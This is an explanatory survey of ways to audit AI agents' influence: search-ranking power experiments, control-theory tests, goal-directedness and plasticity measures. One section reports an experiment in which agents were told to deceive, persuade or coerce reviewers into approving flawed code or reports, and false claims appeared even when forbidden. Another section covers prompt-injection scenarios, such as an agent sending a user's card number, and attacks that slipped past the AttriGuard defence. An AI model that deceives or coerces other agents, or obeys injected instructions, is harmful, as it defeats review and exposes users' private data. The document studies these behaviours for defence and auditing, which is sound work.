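Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Performative Prediction*, connect performative power to whether a platform predicts well by learning what people already like or by steering them towards behaviour that is easier to predict. Hardt and colleagues prove that a firm with little performative power gains little from steering. In one of their models, competition between two firms that offer perfect substitutes reduces each firm's power to zero. They also say that power is only a potential for harm, so showing actual harm takes further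 argument.

Changes in opposite directions don't cancel in this measure. Suppose a new ranking makes ten users in a hundred click on a link they would have ignored and makes another ten ignore a link they would have clicked. The average causal effect on clicks is 0, but the average size of the change is 0.2 clicks per user.

The same is true of the server hall if each hour counts as a participant and the only alternative action is A = 0. Switching to A = 0 changes the temperature by D, whose average size is 2.4 degrees, although the average effect is 0. An auditor can't observe the same hour with and without the controller, but she can sort the hours by load. Switching the controller off makes the hall 2.4 degrees warmer on average when the load is above its usual level and 2.4 degrees cooler when it is below, so averaging the sizes of these two effects gives the full 2.4 degrees.

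A firm's power is the largest effect that any action available to it could have, so the effect of any one of those actions gives a lower bound. Hardt and colleagues obtain such a bound from an existing study of search advertising. Showing an advert in the first position instead of the second added 0.0048 clicks per view, a 21% increase over the second position's average.

### Powermeter: an experiment on Google and Bing

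In 2017 the European Commission fined Google's parent company €2.42 billion for favouring its own shopping comparison service in search results, and the EU's highest court upheld the ruling in 2024. A central question was how much traffic a search engine can redirect by rearranging its page. Mendler-Dünner, Carovano and Hardt measured this without help from the search engines in *An engine not a camera* (2024).

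The researchers built a browser extension called Powermeter. When a participant searched on Google, it hid the page for about 40 milliseconds, picked an arrangement at random and then showed the page in that arrangement. One arrangement left the page unchanged. Three swapped two of the top three ordinary results. The others hid the shopping box, hid the box and the adverts at the top, or hid both and also swapped the first two results. Repeating a search or reloading the page gave the same arrangement, so no search could move between experimental groups. On Bing, the extension tested only a swap of the first two results.

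The study ran for five months with 85 participants. The researchers discarded the first four days of each person's data, when awareness of the study might have affected behaviour, and kept 45,625 clicks, almost all of them on Google.

Moving the top Google result down one place cut its share of clicks from 43% to 24%, and moving it down two places cut its share by 27 percentage points. Under every ordering tested, whichever result came first received the most clicks on average. Google's original ordering still seemed to reflect relevance, because its top result attracted more clicks in first place than the other results did there.

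The effects were larger in combination. Where Google normally showed a shopping box, the top result lost the following shares of its clicks:

| Change to the page | Clicks lost by the top result |
|---|---|
| Adding the box | 23% |
| Adding the box and adverts | 44% |
| Adding the box and moving the result down one place | 53% |
| Adding the box and adverts and moving the result down one place | 66% |

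Only 3.2% of the recorded clicks, fewer than 2,000 across seven arrangements, came from pages with a shopping box, so these figures are less certain than those for simple swaps. The effect of position was even larger on Bing, but that result comes from only about 600 searches.

The 27-point loss is a lower bound on Google's power over clicks on the top result, because Google could make much bigger changes than swapping two results, and because the study measured net changes, in which gains on some searches can offset losses on others. But the bound strictly applies only to searches like those in the study. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues recruited participants through personal contacts, and they acknowledge that the numbers may not carry over to all users. They also note that the Commission's decision reports a similar effect in the UK for a shift of two places.

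To connect clicks with the antitrust case, the paper uses a hypothetical comparison site that gets 80% of its referrals from Google, 70% of them while it ranks first or second. If the site loses an average of about 53% of its clicks from those positions, Google could redirect 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.53, or about 30%, of its traffic. The 80% is close to a figure in the Commission's decision, but the 70% is an assumption.

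### An experiment on influence between AI agents

AI agents increasingly review each other's work, so an auditor may need to know how much one agent can change another's decision. *Inter-Agent Influence* (Smith, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tested this in five simulated settings. In three, one agent asked another to approve something the second agent had grounds to reject: a proposal that had to meet data protection rules, code with a security flaw, or a research report that had to follow a preregistered plan. In the fourth, two agents negotiated a meeting time. In the fifth, two research agents worked on the same problem, and one tried to divert the other to an unproductive approach.

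Some runs instructed the first agent to use persuasion, deception or coercion, and baseline runs did not. For each combination of models and scenario in the first four settings, the researchers planned 100 runs with each instruction and 100 baseline runs. They estimated two effects:

- **The effect of the influence prompt** compares all runs that had the instruction with all baseline runs. It includes runs in which the agent refused to follow the instruction.
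- **The effect of attempting influence** counts only instructed runs in which the agent tried the assigned method and broke no other instruction. It compares them with baseline runs in which the agent did not try to influence the other.

The increases in approval across the three review settings, in percentage points, were:

| Method | Effect of the prompt | Effect of attempting |
|---|---|---|
| Deception | 31.2 | 35.5 |
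| Persuasion | 18.9 | 17.7 |
| Coercion | 5.7 | 15.0 |

The figures for coercion differ mainly because Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused to coerce in 95% of its runs. The effect of the prompt indicates what a malicious instruction would achieve with today's agents. The effect of attempting is closer to what a more willing agent could do, but is less reliable because agents that comply may differ in other ways from those that refuse.

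Smith and colleagues therefore also estimated the effect of attempting coercion using every run, adjusting for how much the instruction increased attempts. This third estimate was about 6 to 10 points, depending on the assumptions, which suggests that 15 is too high.

In the research setting, instructing an agent to persuade raised the share of runs in which the other agent changed direction. The increase averaged 21 percentage points and exceeded 62 points when Claude Sonnet 4.6 faced a copy of itself. In the meeting negotiations, agents told to persuade got their preferred slot in 36% of runs, compared with 3% at baseline, but another 35% of runs ended with no meeting. Influence here depends on both agents and the setting, so an auditor can't measure an agent's influence once and assume it will hold with another partner or in another setting.

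One weakness of the baseline is that its runs of the review settings ended at the reviewer's first decision, while instructed runs continued after a rejection, with up to four messages from each agent. If a reviewer approved 10% of requests at random and decided afresh each time, four chances would raise approval to 34% without any influence. The extra chances probably don't explain most of the result, because coercion had no detectable effect in the data protection setting even with them. A baseline in which the first agent simply asked again would have shown how much they contributed.

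The instructions also didn't isolate the methods. False claims appeared in 57% of the persuasion runs, although the prompt forbade them. Reviewers that approved after a threat never gave the threat as their reason, and nearly all of them approved in their first reply or after the other agent had also argued its case. The experiment therefore measures the effect of telling an agent to persuade or coerce, which is what a prompt auditor needs, but it doesn't show how much persuasion or coercion contributes by itself.

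### When an experiment gives the wrong answer

#### Participants affect each other

Most trials assume that what happens to one participant doesn't affect another. Hardt and colleagues need this assumption to turn the effect of position into a bound on a firm's power. The assumption can fail for navigation apps. A trial that sends a hundred drivers down an empty side road may show that the app can save drivers time, even though sending everyone that way would jam the road and make their trips longer.

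The remedy is to randomise groups that interact little with each other, such as whole cities, though this leaves far fewer units to compare. Powermeter had a related problem because each person made many searches, and a bad result on one could change how they used the next. A Bing experiment in the Commission's investigation ended after a week because users were sensitive to the drop in quality. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues kept their changes small for this reason, and early testers gave no sign of noticing them.

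#### The effect takes longer than the trial

If the walls of the server hall stored heat, so that half of each hour's temperature deviation carried over to the next, one extra degree of cooling would lower the temperature by one degree in the first hour. If the agent kept up the extra cooling, the reduction would approach 1 + ½ + ¼ + …, or 2 degrees. A one-hour trial would measure only half the eventual effect. Switching back and forth every hour would also distort the comparison, because some cooling from each treated hour would carry over into the next untreated one.

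People also adapt. Users who learned that Google's first result was often poor might start to scroll further, which would weaken the effect of position, and website owners might change their pages to suit a new ranking. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner note that the basic theory of performative prediction assumes people respond to a given model the same way each time a firm deploys it. This leaves out effects that build up over time, although others have extended the theory to include them.

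#### The intervention goes beyond normal operation

Setting a variable can create situations that never otherwise occur. Information flow and causal strength both depend on how the hall behaves when the load is high and the cooling is low, a combination the agent never allows. If the load were 6 degrees above its usual level and the cooling 6 degrees below, the hall would be about 12 degrees too hot. The servers might shut down long before that, and then Y = D − A + N would no longer hold.

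Logs can't fill this gap. In an example from Ay and Polani, two switches always have the same setting in normal operation. In one circuit, a lamp follows the first switch. In a second circuit, the lamp follows the first switch when the two switches agree and comes on at random when they don't. The circuits produce identical logs. But when the second switch is set independently, the information flow from the first switch to the lamp is 1 bit in the first circuit and 0.31 bits in the second. Janzing and colleagues likewise assume that the investigator knows how a system responds to combinations that never occur, and acknowledge that observation can't supply this knowledge.

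A safer experiment adds small random changes to the agent's usual action. If the auditor adds a random amount with a variance of 0.25 to the cooling, the variance of the temperature rises only from 1 to 1.25. Over enough hours, she can still see that each extra degree of cooling lowers the temperature by one degree. She can't read the usual information flow directly from this trial because, as Ay and Polani warn, information flows can't be added together like flows of water. She has to estimate the equation for the hall first and then calculate the flow from it, which assumes that the equation also holds for changes much larger than the ones she tried.

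## Testing whether the agent holds the variable at a value

A controller that chooses its cooling at random can have the same information flow and causal strength as one that cancels the heat load. Both affect the hall's temperature, but only the second keeps it near the set point. To tell them apart, an auditor has to see what happens when something pushes the temperature away from the set point.

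In *The Study of Living Control Systems*, Marken illustrates the difference with a comparison that the psychologist William James made in 1890. Iron filings move towards a magnet much as Romeo moves towards Juliet. A card in front of the magnet stops the filings, but if someone builds a wall in front of Juliet, Romeo finds a way past it. Marken concludes that to show purpose, an agent must not only move towards a goal but also change its actions when something gets in the way.

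### The test for the controlled variable

Perceptual control theory, which William Powers and his colleagues began to develop in the 1950s, explains behaviour as the control of what an organism senses. A driver, for example, doesn't repeat a fixed series of steering movements, but makes whatever movements keep the car at the right distance from the middle line. Powers (1979), in *The Nature of Robots*, gives a procedure for finding out which variables a system controls. Slightly condensed, it is:

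1. Propose a variable that the agent might be controlling.
2. Predict how much a disturbance would change it if nothing compensated.
3. Disturb the variable in different directions and by different amounts, and measure what happens.
4. Compare the result with the prediction. If they are about the same, the agent isn't controlling this variable.
5. If the effect is much smaller than predicted, find out what opposes the disturbance and trace it back to the agent.
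6. Find out how the agent senses the variable, and block that sense. The disturbance should now have its full effect. If it doesn't, the agent must be using some other sensor.

If the variable fails, the tester proposes another one and starts again.

Powers gives the example of a life-size statue that hardly tilts when someone pushes it. An iron rod behind the statue would explain this without any control system. But suppose motors tilt the base against every push, and their wires lead to a black box. The tester covers a nearby photocell, thinking the system uses it to detect the statue. This turns on the floodlights, but the statue still resists pushes. She then disconnects four strain gauges in the base, and the next push tilts the statue. The system was sensing where the weight pressed on the base.

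The tester has to find the variable that stays the same, because the agent's reaction alone doesn't show which variable it controls. Marken (2009) points out in *You Say You Had a Revolution* that if a heater near a thermostat makes the furnace burn less, the thermostat doesn't necessarily control temperature, since a system that controls humidity might react to the heater too. Marken also gives the example of a beaver that may build dams to silence the sound of running water. To test this, one could play that sound through a loudspeaker and see whether the beaver piles material around the speaker until the speaker can't be heard.

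### Three disturbances in the server hall

Suppose the auditor switches on extra servers that would raise the hall's temperature, Y, by 3 degrees if nothing compensated. The agent reads the extra load and adds 3 degrees of cooling, so on average Y doesn't change. When the auditor disconnects the load sensor and leaves the cooling at its usual level, the same servers raise Y by 3 degrees. The agent was therefore compensating for the extra heat, and it needed the sensor to do so.

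She then tries a portable heater that the load sensor doesn't register. The agent does nothing, and the hall warms by 3 degrees. Finally, she makes the load sensor read 3 degrees too high. The agent adds unneeded cooling, and the hall ends up 3 degrees too cold. The agent matches its cooling to the sensor reading, which keeps the temperature steady only if the sensor is accurate and registers every source of heat.

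An ordinary thermostat would compensate for the portable heater, because it reads a thermometer in the hall and adjusts the cooling until the reading matches the set point. But if she warms the thermometer itself by 3 degrees, the thermostat cools the hall until the reading matches the set point again, which leaves the hall 3 degrees too cold. Of the three disturbances, only this one can show that the thermostat controls the reading and not the temperature.

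| Disturbance | Change in Y if nothing compensates | With the cooling agent | With a thermostat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra servers | +3 | 0 | 0 |
| Heater that the load sensor misses | +3 | +3 | 0 |
| The controller's own sensor reads 3 degrees too high | 0 | −3 | −3 |

*Average changes in degrees, once the thermostat has settled.*

By Powers's rules, the cooling agent doesn't control the temperature, because it doesn't sense it. Conant and Ashby would still call it a regulator, since they accept regulators that respond to the cause of a disturbance. An audit can use either definition, but its report should list the disturbances that the agent compensates for. If the agent doesn't compensate for a portable heater, "the agent controls the temperature" is too broad a conclusion.

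### Tracking experiments

Powers (1978), in *Quantitative Analysis of Purposive Systems*, applied these ideas to people at a computer screen. Each subject used a handle to move a bar of light, the cursor, up and down. The cursor's position was the sum of the handle's position and a slowly changing random disturbance that the subject couldn't see. When Powers asked practised subjects to hold the cursor level with a row of dots, it typically strayed by only about 2% of the full scale. They did just as well when he asked them to hold it at another position of their choice, so the equipment didn't determine the value.

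In a later experiment, the handle moved four cursors by equal amounts, two of them in the opposite direction to the others. Each cursor also had its own disturbance. Powers asked the subject to pick one cursor and hold it still, and only that cursor stayed in place. The subject lost control of it when Powers covered it with a strip of cardboard, but not when he covered any of the others.

Subjects could also control less obvious features of the display, such as the gap between two cursors or whether three cursors lay in a straight line, so a failed test rules out only the variable that the tester proposed. A tester who checked the cursors one at a time would have seen each one wander and might have wrongly concluded that the subject controlled nothing.

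*The Test for the Controlled Variable*, an online demonstration, uses the method in a game. The player deliberately moves one of three characters, and the computer works out which by correlating each character's movements with the disturbance to it. The chosen character's movements should correlate only weakly with its disturbance, because the player counteracts the disturbance.

How strongly an agent reacts can depend more on its environment than on the agent. Powers changed the link between handle and cursor so that the same handle movement had up to three times as much effect near the edges of the screen as in the middle. Most subjects noticed nothing, and the cursor strayed no more than before, but the relationship between the disturbance and their hand movements changed to match the new link. Marken gives the example of a cyclist who has to brake with a different force when the road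 is wet. An observer might think the cyclist had become more responsive, even though only the road had changed.

#### Controlling something other than what one was told to

*Just Following Instructions* (Marken, 2017) presents a demonstration in which people try to keep a coloured disk the same size while a computer disturbs it. Six grey disks surround it. At first the grey disks stay the same size, and people control the coloured disk well. Then the grey disks start to grow and shrink, and the coloured disk grows and shrinks with them. In Marken's sample results, control is nearly three times more accurate in the first phase than in the second.

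According to Marken, people control the size of the coloured disk relative to its surroundings, and do this well in both phases, though an instructor might conclude that the person had got worse at the task. While the grey disks stay the same, an observer can't tell whether the person is controlling relative size or actual size. An auditor has the same problem if an AI agent has only worked in conditions where the variable in its instructions moves together with another variable.

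### Measures of stability

Comparing expected with actual variation can also produce a score. *Nature of Control* and Powers's 1978 paper both compute one, but they define the expected variation differently.

Powers calculates the variance expected if the person's actions and the disturbances were unrelated by adding up the variance each would produce. In the server hall, the expected variance is 19 (9 from the heat load, 9 from the cooling and 1 from the noise), but the observed variance is 1. Powers turns this comparison into a stability factor, which is 0 without control, negative if the agent stabilises the variable and positive if it destabilises it. Cursors that people controlled typically scored −4 to −9. The other cursors scored between −1 and +1 in short runs but close to 0 in ten-minute runs, so an auditor should not rely on a short log.

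Marken (2014), in *Nature of Control*, divides the variation expected if the person had done nothing by the variation observed. A score of 1 means no control, and good control gives a much higher score. In the server hall, the expected variance is 10.

Expressing both comparisons as ratios of variances shows where they disagree:

| Cooling rule | Observed variance | Expected if cooling and load were unrelated | Ratio | Expected with cooling fixed | Ratio |
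|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A = 0 | 10 | 10 | 1 | 10 | 1 |
| A = 0.5D | 3.25 | 12.25 | 3.8 | 10 | 3.1 |
| A = D | 1 | 19 | 19 | 10 | 10 |
| A = 2D | 10 | 46 | 4.6 | 10 | 1 |
| Random, variance 9 | 19 | 19 | 1 | 10 | 0.5 |

An agent that supplies twice the cooling needed leaves the temperature just as variable as if it had done nothing. Powers's comparison still gives it a ratio of 4.6, because its cooling opposes the load. The same comparison gives a random agent a ratio of 1, although that agent makes the temperature more variable. Marken's comparison correctly shows that the first agent doesn't help and the second does harm, so it is the better choice if the auditor wants to know whether the agent makes the hall's temperature steadier. Powers's comparison is better for detecting whether the agent's actions oppose the disturbances at all.

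The size of a ratio also depends on whether it compares variances or standard deviations. Kennaway uses standard deviations. In one simulation, the disturbance's standard deviation was 23.2 times that of the controller's error, which makes the ratio of variances about 538.

None of these ratios shows whether the agent holds the variable at the intended value. Marken suggests trying to keep the cursor about an inch to the right of its target. The stability score is then high even though the average error is large. An auditor who knows the intended value should report both the stability score and the average error.

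### Goal-directedness

Stability measures suit goals of keeping a variable steady, but not goals such as reaching an exit. In *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) propose a more general measure, maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG), based on the philosopher Daniel Dennett's view that we are justified in attributing goals to a system when this helps to predict its behaviour. MEG is how much better we can predict an agent's behaviour by assuming that it pursues a particular goal.

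To make predictions, they need a model of how an agent with that goal would behave. They don't want to assume that it always succeeds, so they consider every level of success that is possible. For each level, they choose the most random behaviour that achieves it, which avoids assuming anything else about the agent. For a single decision, this gives

p(a | s) = exp(β U(s,a)) / Σ exp(β U(s,a′))

where s is what the agent observes, U(s,a) is the expected utility of action a, and the sum runs over all available actions a′. If β is 0, the model chooses at random, and as β rises it chooses the best action more and more reliably. MEG is then

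MEG = max over β of the average of [log p(a | s) − log (1 / number of actions)]

#### A mouse and some cheese

In their example, a mouse sees cheese to its left or right and moves towards it 80% of the time. Getting the cheese has a utility of +1 and missing it −1, so the mouse's average utility is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6. The calculation works as follows:

1. Start with β = 0. The model moves towards the cheese half the time, so its average utility is 0.
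2. Subtract the model's average utility from the mouse's and add the difference to β. This gives β = 0.6. The model now moves towards the cheese 77% of the time and has an average utility of 0.54.
3. Repeat. β rises to 0.66, then 0.68, and levels off at 0.69, where the model also moves towards the cheese 80% of the time.
4. Compare the predictions. The model's average log probability is 0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2 = −0.50, and that of a random guess is ln 0.5 = −0.69. MEG is the difference, 0.19 nats or 0.28 bits.

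A mouse that always moves towards the cheese scores 0.69 nats, or 1 bit, which is the maximum for a choice between two actions. When an agent makes several decisions in a row, the algorithm also has to work backwards from the last decision to calculate how much each earlier action is worth.

The server hall can be simplified to a similar choice. Suppose the heat load is 3 degrees above or below its usual level with equal probability, and the agent tries to match it by setting the cooling 3 degrees above or below its usual level. An agent that always matches the load scores 1 bit. An agent that tosses a coin or is stuck on the higher setting scores 0, because it matches the load only half the time. MEG therefore distinguishes the regulator from the random controller.

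An agent that always chose the wrong setting would also score 1 bit, because its behaviour is just as predictable from the goal. MacDermott and colleagues mention a version that gives such an agent a negative score. They also prove that the measure is 0 if the agent's actions can't affect the goal, and that doubling every utility doesn't change it. The maximum score rises with the number of decisions and options, so scores from tasks of different sizes aren't directly comparable.

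#### When the goal is unknown

An auditor may suspect that an agent is steering a variable but not know what it is steering towards. The auditor can then compute MEG with whichever utility function over that variable best predicts the agent's behaviour. When there are many possible functions, a neural network can search for the best one, but the search may miss it, so the result is a lower bound on MEG.

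MacDermott and colleagues tested both versions of MEG in Cliff World, a grid of 40 squares where an agent has to reach a goal in one corner while wind sometimes blows it towards a cliff. Both scores fell towards 0 as they made the agent act at random more often. They then made the task easier by extending the goal from one square to as many as four. MEG for the stated goal fell, because succeeding at an easy task is weaker evidence that an agent is pursuing the goal. MEG with an unknown goal stayed high, because the agent always went to the nearest goal squares and so behaved as if those were the only goal squares.

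MEG has several limits as an auditing tool:

- **Access.** It can't be calculated from logs alone, because the auditor has to be able to run different policies in the agent's environment.
- **Scale.** The calculation may be impractical for large systems, and these experiments were small.
- **Choice of variable.** Any agent that always responds to the same situation in the same way can get the maximum score for the "goal" of taking exactly the actions it takes. MacDermott and colleagues therefore say that measuring a language model's goal-directedness towards its own text would reveal little. If the auditor leaves out the variable that the agent cares about, the score may be misleadingly low.
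- **Change of conditions.** Two agents that differ only in their first move may end up in different situations and get very different scores.

A low score can also reflect a lack of skill. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) points out that an agent that keeps failing may be pursuing the goal without being able to reach it. The paper therefore begins with ordinary capability tests. It then tests whether the agent's behaviour stays the same when the layout of a grid changes but the difficulty does not. It also examines the model's internal representations.

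### Optimisation in bits

Another way to measure steering is by how much an agent narrows the range of outcomes. This needs no list of goals, only the entropy of the outcomes with and without the agent's responses. In the split-history method, "without" means that the agent's action stays fixed at what it chose in some other situation. For the server hall, the calculation is:

1. Let the agent respond to the heat load. The variance of Y is 1.
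2. Take the cooling that the agent chose in another hour and hold it fixed while the load and noise vary. The variance of Y is 10.
3. Subtract the entropies. For Gaussian variables, the difference is ½ log₂ (10/1) = 1.66 bits.

This equals the agent's causal strength, but a random controller no longer gets the same score. It scores ½ log₂ (10/19) = −0.46 bits, because its choices make the temperature less predictable. An agent that offsets half the load scores ½ log₂ (10/3.25) = 0.81 bits, and one that supplies twice the cooling needed scores 0.

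In 2024, an independent researcher tried the method on small transformers, the type of neural network behind language models. The models learned to continue a sequence of numbers that followed an almost fixed rule. Reinforcement learning then rewarded them for choosing numbers that made the rule's next output fall in a target set of two, four or six of the eight possible values. If a model hits the target with probability s, and chance alone would hit it with probability p, the expected reduction in entropy is about

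s log₂ (s/p) + (1 − s) log₂ [(1 − s)/(1 − p)]

Always hitting the four-value target takes 1 bit of entropy reduction, and always hitting the two-value target takes 2 bits. For most models, the formula predicted the measured reduction well on the task they had trained for. Models trained on the two-value target often did well on the four-value task too, because the four-value target included both of their values. But they reduced entropy by more than their score on that task required. This kind of excess can be a sign that an agent is pursuing a narrower goal than the one in the test.

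Some results fell below the theoretical minimum, so either the estimates or the assumptions behind the formula were slightly wrong. A fixed action, even a useful one, adds nothing to the score, because replaying it from another situation changes nothing. Like the stability ratios, the score doesn't depend on the value at which the agent holds the variable, so an agent that kept the hall 10 degrees too hot could also score 1.66 bits.

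### Stability without control

A variable can resist disturbances without any agent controlling it. Kennaway's examples are a nail that holds something in place and a ball in a bowl. A control system, by contrast, uses a source of energy to keep its variable at the chosen value. In Kennaway's comparison, a ball under a steady push comes to rest away from the centre, while a simulated controller eventually removes the whole error. An agent can still be controlling a variable when a small error remains, as with Powers's subjects, who left up to about 3% of the disturbance uncorrected.

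In the server hall, thick walls could absorb much of the heat from a portable heater. If the auditor expected a rise of 3 degrees and saw only 1, she might attribute the difference to the agent when the walls caused it. She can avoid this by running the heater again with the agent switched off and using the rise she measures as her prediction.

### Means and ends

An agent may hold a variable steady only because this helps it achieve something else. Suppose a controller keeps a fan at a constant speed to cool a hall. It will compensate for a clogged filter, so fan speed passes the test. To find out whether fan speed is only a means, the auditor could cool the hall another way and see whether the controller lets the fan slow down.

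MEG can't always make this distinction. MacDermott and colleagues prove that if an intermediate variable accounts for the whole statistical connection between an agent's decisions and its target, the agent appears at least as goal-directed towards the intermediate variable as towards the target. This helps auditors get evidence sooner. If an agent steers next week's outcome through tomorrow's, it will also appear to steer tomorrow's, so auditors don't have to wait a week.

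Causal graphs offer a way to work out which variables an agent has reason to control. Everitt, Fox and colleagues, writing for the Causal Incentives Working Group, distinguish two cases:

- **Value of control.** The agent would benefit from controlling the variable if it could. Mr Jones would like to control the weather, because it affects his grass.
- **Instrumental control incentive.** The agent can also influence the variable, and this influence matters to its goal. In the graph, the variable lies on a path of arrows from the agent's decision to its utility, or at the end of one. Mr Jones has such an incentive for the greenness of his grass but not for the weather, which his sprinkler can't change.

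To define the second case precisely, they imagine giving the agent two copies of its decision. One copy affects the world only through the variable, and the other affects the world in every other way. If changing the first copy changes the agent's utility, the agent has an incentive to control the variable. In the server hall, cooling might also dry the air. If the agent's utility depends only on temperature, and humidity doesn't affect temperature, the agent influences humidity but has no incentive to control it.

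This analysis requires a causal graph and an assumption about what the agent's utility depends on. It gives only a yes-or-no answer, and Everitt and colleagues leave the degree of influence for future work. It can also fail when several systems adapt to each other. For example, in one common reinforcement learning design, an "actor" chooses actions and a "critic" scores them. The actor behaves as if it were trying to control the state of its environment, even though it doesn't meet the single-agent definition.

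### Slow and weak control

A short test can miss an agent that compensates slowly. Suppose a thermostat removes 10% of the remaining error each hour. An hour after a disturbance warms the hall by 3 degrees, the hall is still 2.7 degrees too warm, and the auditor may conclude that nothing is controlling it. After 24 hours, the error is down to about 0.24 degrees. Marken found that the same people controlled the shape of a figure quickly but the order in which shapes appeared much more slowly.

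An auditor should try disturbances of several sizes, because a thermostat that tolerates errors of up to 2 degrees won't react to a disturbance of 1 degree, and one whose cooling unit is already at full power can't react to a heat wave. Each disturbance should last at least as long as the agent might take to respond.

Even a thorough test covers only what the agent is controlling at the time. *Ensoul* (2023) notes that the test doesn't reveal every variable a system can control, how to change the value at which it holds a variable, or how to make it switch to controlling a different one. The paper suggests these questions may need separate tests.

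## Separating what the agent adds from what it passes on

Suppose a user asks an AI agent to find a hotel, and the agent reads a web page with a hidden instruction to send the user's card number to a stranger, and obeys it. An auditor who intervened on the agent's action would find that the action had a large effect, because without it the number would have stayed private. But the agent was passing on an instruction that somebody else wrote. The cooling agent is similar, since the heat load determines how much it cools each hour. To separate what an agent adds from what it passes on, an auditor has to look at what determined its actions.

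### Plasticity

Abel, Bowling and colleagues (2025), in *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment*, define an agent's plasticity as the influence of its observations on its actions. They measure it with generalised directed information, which extends directed information to any two periods, such as what an agent read on Monday and what it did on Tuesday. For observations O from step a to step b, it is

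Σ I(Oₐ…Oₖ ; Aᵢ | O₁…Oₐ₋₁, A₁…Aᵢ₋₁)

The sum covers the actions Aᵢ in the second period, except any before step a. The last observation counted is at step k, which is b or i, whichever comes first, so no observation gets credit for an earlier action. Because each term is conditioned on what happened before, Monday's reading gets no credit for a decision that Sunday's instructions had already settled. If several environments are possible, plasticity is the highest value in any of them.

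Suppose an auditor hides an instruction in a test page in half of all runs, chosen at random. An agent that takes the instructed action every time the instruction appears, and never otherwise, has a plasticity of 1 bit. If it takes the action in only half of the runs where the instruction appears, its plasticity is 0.31 bits. The runs have to be chosen at random because plasticity is always 0 in a deterministic environment. If the page always contained the instruction, even the first agent would have a plasticity of 0.

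Abel and colleagues prove that an agent's plasticity equals its environment's empowerment. If Alice and Bob play poker, Alice's plasticity is Bob's empowerment. The hotel agent's plasticity towards web pages is therefore the influence the pages have on it.

They also prove that an agent can't maximise its plasticity and its effective empowerment at the same time. Over the same periods, their sum can't exceed the information that the agent's actions and observations can share. In the simplified server hall, with two heat loads and two matching cooling settings, each choice carries at most 1 bit. If the agent matches the setting to the load, the whole bit comes from the load, so its plasticity is 1 bit and its effective empowerment is 0. If it tosses a coin instead, its plasticity is 0 and almost the whole bit reaches the temperature. The limit doesn't apply across different periods, so an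 agent can spend one hour mostly reading and the next mostly acting.

*A Bellman Optimality Equation for Plasticity* (Lucas and Precup, 2026) presents a method for finding behaviour with high plasticity. It proves that some deterministic policy always maximises its objective. In an environment with two states and two actions, the method produced an agent with about 0.92 bits of plasticity and no effective empowerment. In another environment, the agent could enter a room where its moves worked reliably or one where every move took it somewhere random, and it chose the random room.

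High plasticity doesn't mean an agent responds well. An agent that always chose the wrong cooling setting would still score 1 bit, as with MEG. High plasticity also doesn't mean the agent learns, since the cooling agent never changes its rule. In *Artificial Agency Program*, Csaky (2026) therefore recommends reporting plasticity alongside a measure of learning, such as how much the agent's parameters change.

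### Tracing a tool call to its source

Plasticity is an average, so it doesn't show which particular actions an observation caused. *AttriGuard* (He, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) studies individual tool calls, the commands a language model uses to send an email or transfer money. The goal is to block calls caused by indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the agent reads.

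They imagine a neutral version of this material that keeps the relevant facts but doesn't steer the agent. If p(c) is the probability that the agent makes call c after reading the original, and p₀(c) is the probability after reading the neutral version, then

control effect = log p(c) − log p₀(c)

Control potency is the relative entropy between the two distributions over all possible sets of calls. It measures how strongly the material steers the agent overall.

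Suppose an email assistant will either draft a reply or forward the user's passport number. It forwards the number with probability 0.8 after reading a malicious email, and with probability 0.01 after reading a neutral version. The control effect on forwarding is log₂ (0.8/0.01) = 6.3 bits. The control effect on drafting a reply is log₂ (0.2/0.99) = −2.3 bits, which is negative because the malicious email makes a reply less likely. The control potency is the average of these effects, weighted by the probability of each action after the malicious email, which is 0.8 × 6.3 − 0.2 × 2.3 = 4.6 bits.

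AttriGuard doesn't calculate either quantity exactly, because many commercial models don't provide these probabilities and rewriting can't make a text perfectly neutral. Instead, a language model rewrites the material in less directive terms, and the agent repeats its latest step. If the agent doesn't make an equivalent call again, AttriGuard blocks the original one. On AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated office, banking and travel tasks, this cut the success rate of four standard attacks to about 0% with four models that are now old. Attackers who knew how the defence worked and could keep adjusting their text succeeded in 6.6% of 61 cases with Gemini 2.5 Flash and 9.8% with Llama 3.3 70B.

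All of those successful attacks got the agent to visit a particular website, which it could plausibly have done as part of its task. The attackers therefore needed only a weak hint, and the visit passed the test. A low control effect can show that a call fits the user's request, but it doesn't rule out that an attacker suggested it. The method is also unsuitable when the user has handed over the decision. If someone asks an agent to complete the to-do list in a file, whoever can edit the file can choose the agent's actions.

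*The Why Behind the Action* (2026) divides an agent's history into components, including user input, the agent's thoughts, tool calls, observations and memory, to attribute an action to them. Suppose the hotel agent reads the malicious page, writes a plan to send the card number and then follows it. The plan caused the action, but its content came from the page. To find where the action originated, an auditor has to separate what the plan added from what it took from the page.

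### Intrinsic contribution

Janzing, Blöbaum and colleagues (2021) illustrate this separation with an example about trains in *Quantifying intrinsic causal contributions via structure preserving interventions*. Train A is 10 minutes late. Train B waits for it and then loses another 2 minutes, and train C waits for B. Train C would have avoided all 12 minutes of delay if B had been on time, but B itself added only 2 of them.

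Their measure, intrinsic contribution, applies the same idea to variation over many occasions:

1. Write each variable as a function of its direct causes and a noise term of its own. All the noise terms must be independent.
2. Substitute these equations into one another until the target depends only on noise terms.
3. Credit each variable with the reduction in uncertainty about the target that comes from learning its noise term.

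If the uncertainty measure is variance, the contribution of variable j, given that a set T of other noise terms is already known, is

Var(Y | N_T) − Var(Y | N_T, N_j)

The result can depend on which noise terms are already known, so Janzing and colleagues use Shapley values to average over all orders in which the terms could become known. The order makes no difference in the server hall, because the variances of independent terms add.

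The heat load D has no causes in the hall's causal graph, so it is its own noise term. If the cooling is A = D + e, where e is the agent's random error, substitution gives

Y = D − (D + e) + N = N − e

The load has disappeared from the equation. When the agent makes no errors, e disappears too, so all the variance comes from N and the agent's intrinsic contribution is 0.

This calculation corresponds to an intervention that redraws only a variable's noise and keeps the rule linking the variable to its causes. For a language model, this would mean giving it the same input again with a new random seed. The model's intrinsic contribution comes from the variation between these reruns. A model that always gives the same answer to the same input contributes 0, however much reasoning it does.

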